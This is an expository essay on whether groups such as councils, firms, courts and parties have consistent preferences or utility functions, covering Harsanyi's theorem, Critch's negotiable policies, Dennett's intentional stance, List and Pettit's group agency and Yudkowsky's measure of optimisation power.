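Arrow answered in his second edition of 1963 that transitivity makes a collective choice independent of the path that leads to it. If the village council first votes on the park against the library, and then on the winner against the pool, it builds the pool. If it starts with the library and the pool, it builds the park, and if it starts with the pool and the park, it builds the library. Whoever sets the order of votes therefore picks the project. Charles Plott found in 1973 that path independence requires slightly less than full transitivity, because indifference need not carry over from pair to pair. Allan Gibbard had already shown that relaxing transitivity this way helps little.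 Under any rule that relaxes it and keeps Arrow's other conditions, a fixed set of "oligarchs" get whatever they agree on, and each of them can block any preference opposed to their own.

Arrow's reply gives a group a reason to want consistent preferences but does not show that it has them. Buchanan was right that the members' own consistency does not guarantee the group's. But his argument leaves open that some groups may have consistent preferences anyway, which raises the question of what those preferences would have to look like.

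### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi answered that question in 1955, using preferences over lotteries where Arrow had used rankings. Take a fixed set of n members and a set of outcomes, with everyone accepting the same stated probabilities. Suppose that

- each member's preferences over the lotteries satisfy the four axioms, so that member i has a vNM utility function uᵢ;
- the group's preferences over the same lotteries satisfy the axioms too, so that it has a vNM utility function u;
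- whenever every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

Then there are numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b such that, in the notation of Mongin (1994),

u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b.

The constant b affects no choice, so in effect the group maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof for two people that needs almost no mathematics. Suppose Cleo has left the council, Ada cares only about what it builds in her street, and Bram cares only about what it builds in his. Each assigns a utility of 1 to a park and 0 to nothing being built. Ada assigns 0.7 to a playground, and Bram assigns 0.5 to a bus shelter. The council assigns 0 to building nothing, 1 to building both parks, and 0.4 to building only Ada's park.

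Ada is indifferent between a playground and a 0.7 chance of a park, and Bram gets nothing either way. Both are indifferent, so the council must be too. A park for Ada and nothing for Bram is worth 0.4 to the council, so a playground for Ada and nothing for Bram is worth 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28.

The next step compares two coin tosses. In one, heads brings both the playground and the shelter, and tails brings neither. In the other, heads brings only the playground, and tails only the shelter. Each toss gives Ada an even chance of her playground and Bram an even chance of his shelter. Both are therefore indifferent between the tosses, so the council is too. This means that half the value of "both" equals half the value of "playground only" plus half the value of "shelter only", so the value of building both is the sum of the values of building each alone.

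The same reasoning applies to the two parks. Together they are worth 1 and Ada's alone is worth 0.4, so Bram's alone is worth 0.6. His shelter is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the playground and the shelter together are worth 0.28 + 0.3 = 0.58. In general, the council's utility is 0.4 times Ada's plus 0.6 times Bram's.

This proof assumes that the council can give Ada anything on her list together with anything on Bram's. Harsanyi's proof relied on the same assumption, but he didn't state it until 1992, after Michael Resnik had pointed it out. Later proofs don't need the assumption, but without it more than one set of weights may fit. The indifference condition also doesn't guarantee that the weights are positive. A council that ignored Bram and always wanted the opposite of what Ada wants would satisfy it, with a negative weight for Ada. To exclude such cases, one has to require that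 the group prefer a lottery to another whenever some member prefers it and no member prefers the other.

The weighted sum avoids Arrow's theorem because it uses information that his fourth condition forbids. Ada's preferences about gambles determine how far a playground lies below a park on her utility scale. If those preferences change, the council may reverse its choice between two projects even though neither member's ranking of the two has changed.

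### The group's utility function is a premise

Harsanyi's theorem assumes, as the second of its three suppositions, that a group of rational people has a utility function, so it doesn't prove that one exists. The original three-member council can meet the other two conditions without having a utility function. Its members can satisfy the first, and the council satisfies the third because whenever all three members are indifferent between two projects, nobody votes for either, and the council is indifferent as well. Yet the council's preferences are still circular. Harsanyi's result narrows down what the utility function of a firm or country could be, if it has one.

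*A fungibility theorem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a related result that doesn't need the premise. It considers policies that cover every situation the decision-maker may face, and assumes that the decision-maker can also choose between policies at random. Any Pareto efficient policy then maximises some weighted sum of the values at stake, with no negative weights. The post applies this to one person with conflicting aims, and mentions that it could also apply to populations. So a group that took every opportunity to help some members without making the others worse off would act as if it had a utility function, at least in that one choice of policy.

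In the discussion under *A fungibility theorem*, a commenter objected that the weights may depend on what is on offer. John Nash's 1950 bargaining rule shows how this can happen. Under the rule, people choose the option that maximises the product of their gains over what each would have without an agreement. If Ada and Bram can divide 10 units of utility between them one year, they settle on 5 each. The next year, Ada gains two units for every unit Bram gives up, so she could have at most 20 and he could have at most 10. The rule now gives Ada 10 and Bram 5. Both agreements are efficient, but no single weighted sum fits both years, because the first agreement maximises a weighted sum only if the weights are equal, and the second only if Bram's weight is twice Ada's. Equal weights in the second year would have given Ada all 20.

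The reply in the discussion was that Ada and Bram could do better by agreeing in advance on one policy for both kinds of year, given how likely each kind is. That is correct, and an efficient policy of this sort has fixed weights. But agreeing on one requires much more of a group than striking an efficient bargain whenever the chance comes up, and bargaining case by case is closer to how coalitions and business partners behave.

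Harsanyi's theorem also leaves a gap when applied to humankind, because it assumes a fixed membership, while policies affect who will be born. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2020) extends this kind of aggregation to populations that vary, and proves theorems that do not need the expected-utility axioms.

### What the sum measures, and whose units it uses

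Harsanyi took his theorem as an argument for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, objected that a sum of vNM utilities need not be a sum of well-being, because vNM utilities represent how people choose between gambles. Someone's well-being might rise in equal steps while their vNM utility rises in smaller and smaller steps.

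Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this with a utility equal to the square root of well-being. Giving two people 5 units of well-being each produces the same total well-being as giving one person 10 and the other none. But the utilities add up to about 4.5 in the equal case and 3.2 in the unequal one, so a group that maximises total utility prefers equality. The square root also makes each person cautious, so they would rather have 5 units for sure than toss a coin for 10 or nothing. Harsanyi's conditions thus tie the group's dislike of inequality to its members' dislike of risk, whatever the numbers are called.

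Harsanyi never accepted the criticism. He wrote that if Sen agreed that society should maximise a sum of vNM utilities, refusing to call them welfare was an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves sides with Harsanyi for a different reason in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. She argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" had no definite scale. People could say that one life went better than another, but "twice as much better" could mean several things, and vNM utility is a legitimate way to settle which. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) side with Sen in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, but still reach a conclusion close to Harsanyi's. They start from an independent utilitarian ranking of options without risk, and prove that anyone who meets the theorem's conditions must rank social states by a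 weighted version of that utilitarian sum.

Sen questions only the function's value as a guide to the good, not the mathematics, so his objection does not affect whether a group has a vNM utility function.

The choice of units also affects what the weights mean. A vNM utility function has no natural unit, so Ada's scale could run from 0 to 10 instead. Her weight would then be 0.04 rather than 0.4, and the council would make the same decisions. Weights of 0.4 for Ada and 0.6 for Bram could therefore mean that the council cares more about Bram, or that it treats the two equally and believes a park does more for Bram than for Ada.

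Philosophers disagree about whether the theorem involves comparing different people's utilities. John Broome argued that it presupposes such comparisons, and Richard Jeffrey that they follow from it. Jacob Nebel argued in 2022 that it neither presupposes nor implies them, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree, because the sum adds amounts on the group's own scale. Harsanyi held that a group satisfying his conditions must act *as if* it compared its members' utilities, much as someone who bets consistently acts as if they had a probability for every event. Requiring that it make no difference which person has which level of well-being would give equal weights, but anyone applying that principle must already be able to tell when two people are equally well off. The theorem therefore does not help a group choose its weights, and inferring them from a committee's past decisions is a separate problem.

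### Diamond's coin toss

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued against the assumption that a group's preferences should satisfy independence. Suppose Ada and Bram both need a kidney, only one is available, and they are alike in every relevant respect. The council is indifferent between Ada getting it (A) and Bram getting it (B). Should it also be indifferent between either outcome and tossing a coin to decide?

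Under the independence axiom it has to be. Since A and B are equally good, mixing each of them half and half with B must give equally good lotteries. One mixture is the coin toss, and the other is simply B:

½A + ½B ∼ ½B + ½B = B.

Many people still think the toss is better, because it gives both patients a chance. A council that agrees with them and ranks all lotteries consistently violates independence, so it has no vNM utility function over who gets the kidney. Authorities have acted this way, using lotteries to allocate school places, housing and military call-ups when an official could have picked names.

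Harsanyi can accept some of those lotteries. A council may toss a coin to prevent bribery or quarrels, in which case it chooses the toss for its effects. Diamond's case has no such effects. Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who decide on behalf of others should meet higher standards of rationality than they do in private life. He added that a further lottery would be unnecessary, because the "great lottery of (pre-)life" had already given everyone an equal chance of being either patient. This second argument is weak, because Bram was never in a position to be born as Ada, and if a draw of that kind made every later allocation fair, it would also excuse an official who always chose his friends.

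A better reply is to describe the outcomes differently. "Bram gets the kidney after a fair toss" and "Bram gets the kidney because the council picked him" may be different outcomes, because the second is unfair to Ada. The toss is then not a mixture of A and B, so a council may prefer it without breaking the axiom. Broome has defended this approach at length. He counts the unfairness as a harm to the person who suffers it. Fairness is then part of the members' own good, so Harsanyi's theorem can take account of it.

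If outcomes could be redescribed without limit, the axiom would be impossible to violate, as in the example of the guest choosing between fruits. Including fairness in the description is easier to justify than including most other features, because people recognised fairness as a reason long before anyone needed to rescue an axiom. But the axioms also require the council to rank every lottery over the new outcomes, including one in which "Bram gets the kidney after a fair toss" is certain from the start. It is hard to see how that could be certain, since a fair toss could go the other way. The council can therefore still have a utility function, but the function depends partly on preferences that the council could never act on.

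Another objection accepts independence but rejects the indifference condition. In the proof, one coin toss brings either both a playground and a shelter or neither, and the other brings exactly one of them. Ada and Bram are each indifferent between the two tosses. But with the first they either both gain or both go without, while the second always leaves one of them worse off than the other. A council that values equality for its own sake therefore has a reason to prefer the first. Such a council may well have a vNM utility function, but not one that is a weighted sum of its members' functions.

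### Members who disagree about the facts

So far, everyone has accepted the same probabilities, as they would at a roulette table. Members of real groups disagree about what will happen, and Harsanyi's conditions then conflict with one another.

Suppose Ada thinks rain is 80 per cent likely on the day of the village fair, and Bram thinks it is 20 per cent likely. Each stakes 1 unit of utility on their own view and pays a fee of 0.1 to the person who holds the stakes. Ada expects to gain 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.5, and so does Bram, so both want the bet. But if it rains, Ada gains 0.9 and Bram loses 1.1, and if it stays dry, the amounts swap. The equally weighted sum of their gains and losses is −0.2 in either case. A council that maximises this sum will forbid the bet whatever it believes about the weather, even though every member wants it.

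Unequal weights would let the council approve this bet, but it would then refuse other bets that both members favour. Suppose the council settles on a 60 per cent chance of rain. Someone offers Ada a gamble in which she wins 1 if it rains and loses 2 if it does not, and offers Bram a tiny sum for letting it go ahead. By her own probabilities Ada expects to gain 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so both are in favour. By the council's, she will lose 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on average, so the council refuses if Bram's sum is small enough. A gamble like this exists for every probability except Ada's 80 per cent, so the council must adopt her probability unless it gives her no weight. By the same argument, it must adopt Bram's unless it gives him no weight. It can't adopt both, so it must give one of them no weight.

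In 1979 Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved that any procedure that combines the members' probabilities into one set of beliefs, separately combines their utilities into one set of values, and always respects unanimous preferences must make one member a dictator. In 1995 Mongin obtained similar results in Savage's framework, where probabilities come from preferences. If the members differ enough in both beliefs and values, a group that maximises expected utility and follows their unanimous preferences must have the same preferences as one of its members. Under stronger versions of unanimity, no group preferences meet these conditions, not even those of a single member.

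This obstacle is more serious than Diamond's because it requires only ordinary differences of opinion, not a special concern for fairness. The most promising way round it is to question whether unanimous agreement should always bind the group. Ada and Bram agree to the bet for incompatible reasons, and at least one of them is badly mistaken about the odds. Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont argued in 1998 that people have the last word on their tastes, but that their beliefs about the world don't deserve the same deference. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler showed in 2004 that if the group has to follow unanimous preferences only where the members also agree on the relevant probabilities, it can have a weighted average of their beliefs and a weighted sum of their utilities. The group then has a utility function, though it sometimes rejects an option that all its members prefer.

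### Weights that follow the better forecaster

Ada and Bram may not want to be overruled. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asked what policy two parties with different beliefs and values should choose for a machine that will act for both, when neither can persuade the other. The result also applies to a trustee or a company. It assumes that the parties choose the whole policy before the machine observes anything, and that each knows what the other believes.

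An efficient policy, judged by each party's own beliefs, maximises

w₁ × (what Ada expects) + w₂ × (what Bram expects)

for some weights w₁ and w₂. What Ada expects at the outset is an average over everything the machine might observe, and each possible observation counts in proportion to the probability she gives it. The same goes for Bram. Collecting the terms that belong to one observation o, we find that once the machine has seen o it should act as if the weights were

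w₁P₁(o) and w₂P₂(o),

where P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the probabilities that Ada and Bram gave to o beforehand. Each party's weight grows or shrinks according to how well they predicted what happened.

If Ada and Bram start with equal weights and it rains, their weights become 0.8 and 0.2, a ratio of 4:1. After a second rainy day with the same forecasts, the ratio is 16:1, and a dry day after that would bring it back to 4:1. If they make the bet at the fair and it rains, Ada gets 0.9 and Bram gets −1.1, so with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 the sum is 0.72 − 0.22 = 0.5. If it stays dry, their results and weights are swapped and the sum is again 0.5. A trustee who shifts the weights in this way would allow the bet, as both members want.

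Critch proves with a second example that fixed weights cannot achieve as much. A robot will divide a cake between two people. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. One is 90 per cent sure the cake will be red, and the other is 90 per cent sure it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot with fixed and roughly equal weights always splits the cake, because 20 + 20 is more than 30, so each person expects only 20. If one person has more than two thirds of the total weight, that person gets the whole cake and the other gets nothing. At exactly two thirds, the robot could either split the cake or give it all to the favoured person, and the other still cannot expect more than 20.

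Neither person in this example cares about the colour of the cake, which matters only because they predict different colours. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, therefore describe an efficient policy as settling bets. When both parties have the same beliefs, they make the same predictions, so the ratio between the weights stays constant, which gives Harsanyi's formula as a special case.

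A group with such a policy has a utility function in one sense. Critch shows that the policy is optimal for a single decision-maker who believes that a hidden coin toss, weighted w₁ to w₂, has determined both whose picture of the world is true and whose utility function is the right one to maximise. Rain is then evidence both that Ada's picture is true and that her utility function is the right one. As Critch admits, the hidden coin is a fiction, and it mixes questions of fact with questions of value, which neither Ada nor Bram does. A newly arrived observer would see a group that cared almost entirely about Ada after two rainy days, or about Bram after two dry ones. The group's unchanging utility function ranks whole policies from the starting point, and the group's behaviour over any later period may not reveal it.

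The agreement also needs someone to enforce it, because Bram has a strong incentive to back out after rain. Members may exaggerate their beliefs during the negotiations. Efficiency alone does not determine the starting weights, since a policy that serves Ada and ignores Bram is efficient too. *A fungibility theorem* adds in an addendum that which policies look efficient depends on whether people judge them by their current beliefs or their earlier ones, and it is not obvious which they should use.

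### Members who discount the future differently

Time can have the same effect as disagreement, even among people who agree on all the facts. Suppose Ada values a benefit one year away at 0.9 of its value today, a benefit two years away at 0.9 × 0.9, and so on. Bram is less patient, with a factor of 0.5. The village owns a wood that will give each of them 10 units of utility if the council fells it next year, or 14 if the council waits until the year after.

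Ada always wants to wait, since 0.9 × 14 = 12.6 is more than 10. Bram never does, since 0.5 × 14 = 7 is less than 10. Neither will change their mind as the date approaches. If the council averages their valuations with equal weights, felling next year is worth 10 × (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 7 and felling the year after is worth 14 × (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 7.42, so it plans to wait. A year later, felling at once is worth 10 and waiting one more year is worth 14 × 0.7 = 9.8, so the council decides to fell at once.

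Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved in 2015 that this problem is general. If members all receive the same stream of benefits but discount it at different constant rates, any way of combining their utility functions that respects unanimity and has no dictator leads to plans that the group will later want to abandon. A group that uses a weighted sum is always biased towards the present, as the council is. In an experiment that Jackson and Yariv reported in 2014, participants chose for other people with different discount rates. About three quarters of the participants showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent over time.

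The council could stick to its plan if it let the members' weights change over time, as they do in Critch's result. Judged from the first meeting, a year's delay multiplies Ada's share by 0.9 and Bram's by 0.5, so at the second meeting their weights should be in the ratio 9:5. Waiting is then worth about 10.6, against 10 for felling at once, so the wood stands for another year. But Bram would have to accept losing influence every year simply because he is impatient. If he insists on an equal say at each meeting, the council's utility function changes from one meeting to the next.

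## Treating organisations as agents because it predicts them, 1971 to 2011

Harsanyi and his successors started with the members' utility functions and asked what the group's function would have to be. One can instead start with the organisation and ask whether an observer can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed this test for people, animals and machines, and Christian List and Philip Pettit later built on it to argue that some organisations are agents in their own right.

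### The intentional stance

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) distinguished three ways of predicting a chess computer's next move. From the *physical stance*, an observer traces the currents through its circuits, which would work in principle but is far too laborious. From the *design stance*, the observer follows the steps of the program and assumes nothing breaks down. The best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict this way. An opponent does better to take the *intentional stance*. He assumes the computer has goals, such as checkmate and winning pieces, and information about the board. He then works out the most rational move and expects the computer to make it.

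A prediction can be useful without being exact. Dennett (1981) pointed out in *True Believers* that most chess positions allow many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen have anything in their favour. An observer who knows a politician's aims may be confident that she will side with the unions against her party, even though nobody can predict the exact words of her speech.

In *True Believers* Dennett turned the method into a definition. All it takes for a system to have beliefs and desires is that ascribing them predicts its behaviour reliably and across many situations. Even a thermostat qualifies at the bottom of the scale, since it turns off the boiler once it "believes" that the room is warm enough. But its "belief" is hardly about heat, because the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett imagined giving the thermostat eyes, some geography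 and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the mechanism could do, until only one interpretation of its internal states is practical. By this measure a firm, which reads sales figures, signs contracts and hires staff, has much more definite beliefs and goals than a thermostat.

### Whether agency depends on the observer

If something is an agent because treating it as one helps predict it, then agency seems to depend on who is predicting. An engineer who understands a thermostat can predict it without attributing beliefs to it. The philosopher Robert Nozick extended the objection to people by imagining Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone, and so would not need to attribute beliefs to us either. Dennett had invited the objection in 1971, when he wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation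 to the strategies of someone trying to predict it.

He replied that an observer chooses whether to take the intentional stance, but not whether its predictions succeed. The Martians could predict the finger movements a stockbroker makes when dialling to order 500 shares in General Motors. They would miss that countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have affected the market in the same way. This argument applies well to organisations. A firm can place the same order through any of a dozen employees, and its rivals only need to know that it wants the shares.

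Predictive success alone is too weak a test, because it would count a rock as an agent that wants to convince observers it is a rock. Dennett's own example was a lectern that wants to stay where it is. He excluded such cases because people already knew what the lectern would do and chose the desire to fit. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposed a *unity condition*. An animal seeks food in many ways, and probably no single chemical explanation covers all of them and nothing else, so "it wants food" adds to the chemical explanations. A simple thermostat fails this condition because one mechanism explains everything it does.

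In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) made the reply more precise with a picture of 900 black and white dots. Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits. If the picture shows regular bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer. Dennett counted a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description. Beliefs and desires are real in this sense because they summarise behaviour that would otherwise take an enormous record.

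Two different descriptions may summarise the same behaviour well. In Dennett's example, Brown and Jones ascribe different beliefs and desires to Ella. Both predict most of what she does, and each treats his failed predictions as noise. Dennett held that there may be no fact about which description is right, so the observer may choose either. One analyst may describe a firm as pursuing profit with occasional lapses, and another may describe it as pursuing growth with different lapses. If the two descriptions are equally short and accurate, Dennett's criterion gives the firm no single revealed utility function.

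Later philosophers have tried to make agency depend less on the observer's interpretation. Tyler Millhouse, in *Really Real Patterns* (2022), required that a short program be able to translate the system's physical states into the pattern, so that the interpreter cannot supply most of the pattern. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, treats predictive success as evidence of agency, not its definition, as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. On this view, an organisation could be an agent even if nobody had tried to predict its behaviour, and observers could be wrong about which organisations are agents.

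### The discursive dilemma

Beliefs and desires predict little if they contradict each other. Majority voting can make a group's judgments contradictory, much as it made the village council's preferences circular. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates this with an example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges hear a claim for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and she breached it.

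| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Although each judge's answers are consistent, the majority inconsistently holds that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it, and that she is not liable. This can happen because only Judge 3 said yes to both contract and breach.

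List and Pettit proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. Suppose a group of two or more people has to judge two separate statements and the claim that both are true. No procedure can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every combination of members' judgments, as long as each member's own judgments are complete, consistent and include whatever follows from them.
- It gives no member's judgments special weight.
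- It treats all statements alike, so that two statements with the same supporters get the same verdict.
- The group's judgments are also complete, consistent and include whatever follows from them.

The theorem resembles Arrow's, but it concerns yes-or-no judgments instead of rankings. List and Pettit compare the two theorems in a second paper, *Aggregating sets of judgments* (2004).

The table proves it for three people. Two judges accept "there was a contract", two accept "she breached it", and two accept "these are not both true". Since the procedure must ignore which judges support a statement and treat all statements alike, it has to accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is contradictory. Rejecting all three is also contradictory, because a court that rejects "these are not both true" must accept that both are true, yet it has rejected each one.

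A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions. A premise-based procedure gives up the condition that all statements are treated alike. The court votes only on the contract and the breach, and those answers determine whether the defendant is liable. The court then holds her liable even though two of the three judges think she isn't.

A group can even approve something that all its members oppose. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees who jointly own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so if and only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises and accepts the other two, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each premise, so the premise-based procedure approves it.

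The other ways out also have drawbacks. The members could let one person decide, or they could accept only what a large enough majority supports, which for three linked questions means more than two thirds. The three judges would then have to be unanimous, and since they are not unanimous on any question in the table, the court would have no view. Majority voting also gives consistent judgments when the members can be lined up so that, on every question, those who say yes are all at one end. With an odd number of members, the group's judgments are then those of the person in the middle, so nobody needs a separate theory of what the group thinks.

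### Why a firm qualifies and a crowd does not

Most organisations face their questions over time, not all at once. List and Pettit describe a political party that announces in January that it will cut taxes and in June that it will spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending. A majority might support each of the first two policies but oppose cutting other spending. To keep its programme consistent, the party needs a way to weigh its earlier decisions against what its members now want.

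*Group agency* (List and Pettit, 2011) concludes that organisations which manage this really are agents, over and above the individuals who make them up. According to the summary of this theory in *Can groups be autonomous rational agents?* (Andric, 2014), churches, commercial corporations and political parties qualify because they have beliefs and desires and can process and act on them.

List stresses in *Group agency and social ontology* that group agency has individualistic foundations. The employees' votes and the procedure fully determine what their company decides. But an observer can't work out the decision from the employees' opinions on the sacrifice alone. Suppose the three employees of a second company also all oppose the sacrifice, because they all think the danger is trivial. That company rejects the guard, while the first buys it. To predict either decision, an observer has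 to know which premises the company accepts.

People leaving a stadium have no procedure for forming a collective view, and nobody would revise such a view if it conflicted with an earlier one. If the crowd runs from a fire, saying that it "wants to get out" predicts its movements, but only because each person wants to get out. Humankind is more like the crowd than the company in its ability to form and revise collective views.

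A purely predictive test counts more groups as agents. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, count a group as an agent whenever treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed predicts its behaviour, and they formalise this with causal models. They suggest that the test might apply to an improvising jazz ensemble or a school of fish avoiding a predator, neither of which needs a leader. The two approaches therefore classify groups differently when they behave predictably without deciding anything together.

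### The individualist objection

Many philosophers think that talk of what a corporation wants is only a convenient way of talking about people. Kirk Ludwig defends such a view in *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017). Corporations seem to have goals of their own because their structure outlasts the people who fill its roles. Ludwig replies that a role is a function that people collectively accept someone as having, and that the person performs it through their own intentional actions. On this account, a corporation can act through people such as its finance director without having a mind of its own.

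List and Pettit can accept nearly all of this, since they also hold that a group acts only through its members. They argue for treating groups as agents because of what it explains. Someone who knew what each employee did and thought could predict that the company would buy the guard, much as the Martians could predict the broker's phone call. But she would miss what the company has in common with other companies that accept the same premises but have quite different staff.

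Lars Moen's objection is more fundamental because it challenges the predictions themselves. In *Eliminating Group Agency* (2023), he argues that List and Pettit overlook strategic voting. Suppose the first employee thinks the danger is serious and the loss of pay bearable, but the guard useless. If she pretends to think the danger is trivial, that premise loses its majority and the company rejects the sacrifice, as she and both her colleagues want. The company's official view is then that there is no serious danger, although two of its three members believe there is. If a manufacturer offered a better guard free of charge, an observer who trusted the official view would expect the company to refuse, but the two employees who think the danger is serious would have good reason to accept. Moen concludes that when strategic voting leads groups to form false beliefs, treating them as agents will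 not help explain or predict their behaviour.

How much this matters depends on what the members care about. Franz Dietrich and List showed in 2007 that the premise-based procedure is safe from manipulation if members want the group to get the reasons right. If they care only about the conclusion, the procedure leads in equilibrium to the same decisions as voting on the conclusion directly. Judges who have to publish their reasons may be closer to the first case. Moen (*Collective agency and positive political theory*, 2024) applies his argument to legislatures and political parties, where members have strong reasons to care about the result. So List and Pettit's account is most convincing where a group's members take its reasons seriously, which a written procedure alone cannot guarantee.

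### Whether a court has a utility function

The United States Supreme Court is a good test case because it publishes its votes and its reasons. It has a clear boundary and remains the same court when justices retire. Its options are also fairly clear, since in most cases it either upholds or overturns a lower court's decision.

The US Supreme Court's judgments are less consistent than List and Pettit's account calls for. In *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater* (1949), the court upheld a law that let residents of Washington, D.C. sue citizens of the states in federal courts. Three of the nine justices relied on one constitutional argument and two on another. Six justices rejected the first argument and seven rejected the second, but the law stood because five justices supported it.

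In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), the votes on the premises decided the case instead. Five justices held that a police informant had coerced a murder suspect's confession. Justice Anthony Kennedy disagreed but accepted their ruling, and cast the deciding vote to hold that using the confession at trial had not been harmless. The court therefore upheld an order for a new trial, although only four justices would have voted for one if each had followed their own view of the whole case. Predicting the 1949 and 1991 rulings would have required knowing how the court would combine the justices' opinions, as well as the opinions themselves.

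Even a court that always used the premise-based procedure might not have a vNM utility function. In a civil claim, the claimant usually has to show that each element is more likely than not. Suppose a court puts the chance of a valid contract at 60 per cent and, independently, the chance of a breach at 60 per cent. It accepts both premises and finds the defendant liable, although the chance that both are true is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. In another case, it puts these chances at 90 and 45 per cent. It finds no breach and dismisses the claim, although the chance that both premises are true is 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405, higher than in the first case.

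If only the correctness of the verdict matters, a court that maximised expected utility would find a defendant liable whenever the probability of liability exceeded a fixed threshold, which would depend on how much worse it is to condemn wrongly than to dismiss wrongly. This court condemns at a probability of 0.36 and dismisses at 0.405, so no threshold fits both verdicts. Its yes-or-no judgments are complete and consistent in each case, but in making them the court discards the probabilities needed to calculate expected utility.

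The formal results in *Group Agency* mostly concern yes-or-no attitudes of this kind. An organisation could also vote on probabilities and values, since List and Pettit allow judgments such as "the chance of a breach is 60 per cent". But if its members disagree about both, it may have to overrule a unanimous preference, as Hylland and Zeckhauser found. List's definition of agency requires less. Under it, a desire can be a target to achieve, a ranking of possible states or an assignment of utilities to them, so a church with stable doctrines and a clear mission could be an agent without any attitude to a gamble between two of its aims.

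## Defining an optimisation process by its effects or its workings, from 2008

Dennett judged a system by whether describing it as having goals helps an observer predict it. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, took up the idea and added a number for how strongly a system steers towards its goals. He wanted it to cover natural selection, which has no mind, as well as things no single mind could achieve. In the comments on his post *Optimization* (2008), he gave the example of a nuclear power plant, which takes many crews of people, an economy and a history of science to produce. For that reason he preferred the term "optimization process" to "optimizer".

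### Counting the outcomes that would have been as good

Yudkowsky set out his measure more fully in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs a ranking of the possible outcomes and a way of counting them. The score of an outcome, in bits, is

−log₂(number of outcomes at least as good ÷ number of all outcomes).

Suppose a firm can build a warehouse on any of 1,024 sites and picks the one with the lowest delivery costs. Only 1 of the 1,024 sites is that good, and 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10, so the choice scores 10 bits. The second-best site would score 9 bits, and the 512th-best would score 1.

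A different ranking gives the same choice a different score. If the site the firm chose is only 512th for its workers' journeys, the firm has 10 bits of power over delivery costs and 1 bit over commuting. The score also depends on how the options are counted. If the sites lie in eight towns and an analyst counts towns instead of sites, the firm has found the best of eight, which scores 3 bits. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) similarly objects to describing a result as one that would take "a million random tries", because the phrase means little until somebody specifies how to make the tries.

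A firm that chose its site at random would also score 10 bits once in every 1,024 draws on average, so a single good outcome is weak evidence of optimisation. A good outcome can even be evidence against optimisation. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined knowing that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, in which case a result of 10 bits would suggest that no optimiser was at work.

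The score also includes help that a system gets from its surroundings. Another commenter doubted that the measure could distinguish intelligence from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he would reserve "intelligence" for efficient optimisation across many domains, and suggested dividing the score by the resources used. This is hard to do for a firm, because its resources include roads, courts and schools that it did not build.

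Yudkowsky proposed that when a process's preference ranking is unknown, an observer can infer it from part of the evidence and use it to predict the rest. The inference is worthwhile only if stating the process's goals and optimisation power makes the whole description shorter. A coin that always lands heads fails this test, because "it always lands heads" is shorter than any description that gives the coin a goal. The test is close to Dennett's criterion for a real pattern.

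Yudkowsky held that a system with a circular ranking is not optimising as it goes round, unless the stages along the way are themselves valuable. In evolution, for example, one variant of a gene may displace a second, which displaces a third, which displaces the first. By this standard, the village council would not be optimising if it kept replacing the park with the pool, the pool with the library and the library with the park. But a commenter pointed out that apparent cycles can be sensible. For example, a prisoner whose jailer offers food, water or a book every few hours will not choose the same thing each time.

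### Bottle caps and livers

Daniel Filan argued in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018) that a system doesn't necessarily optimise for something just because that thing would be much scarcer without it. One of his two counterexamples is a bottle lid, which keeps water in far more reliably than a loose lid or none, but is only a rigid object that somebody designed for the purpose. Filan conceded that Yudkowsky could exclude the lid, because "a rigid object of this shape" describes it more simply than any goal does.

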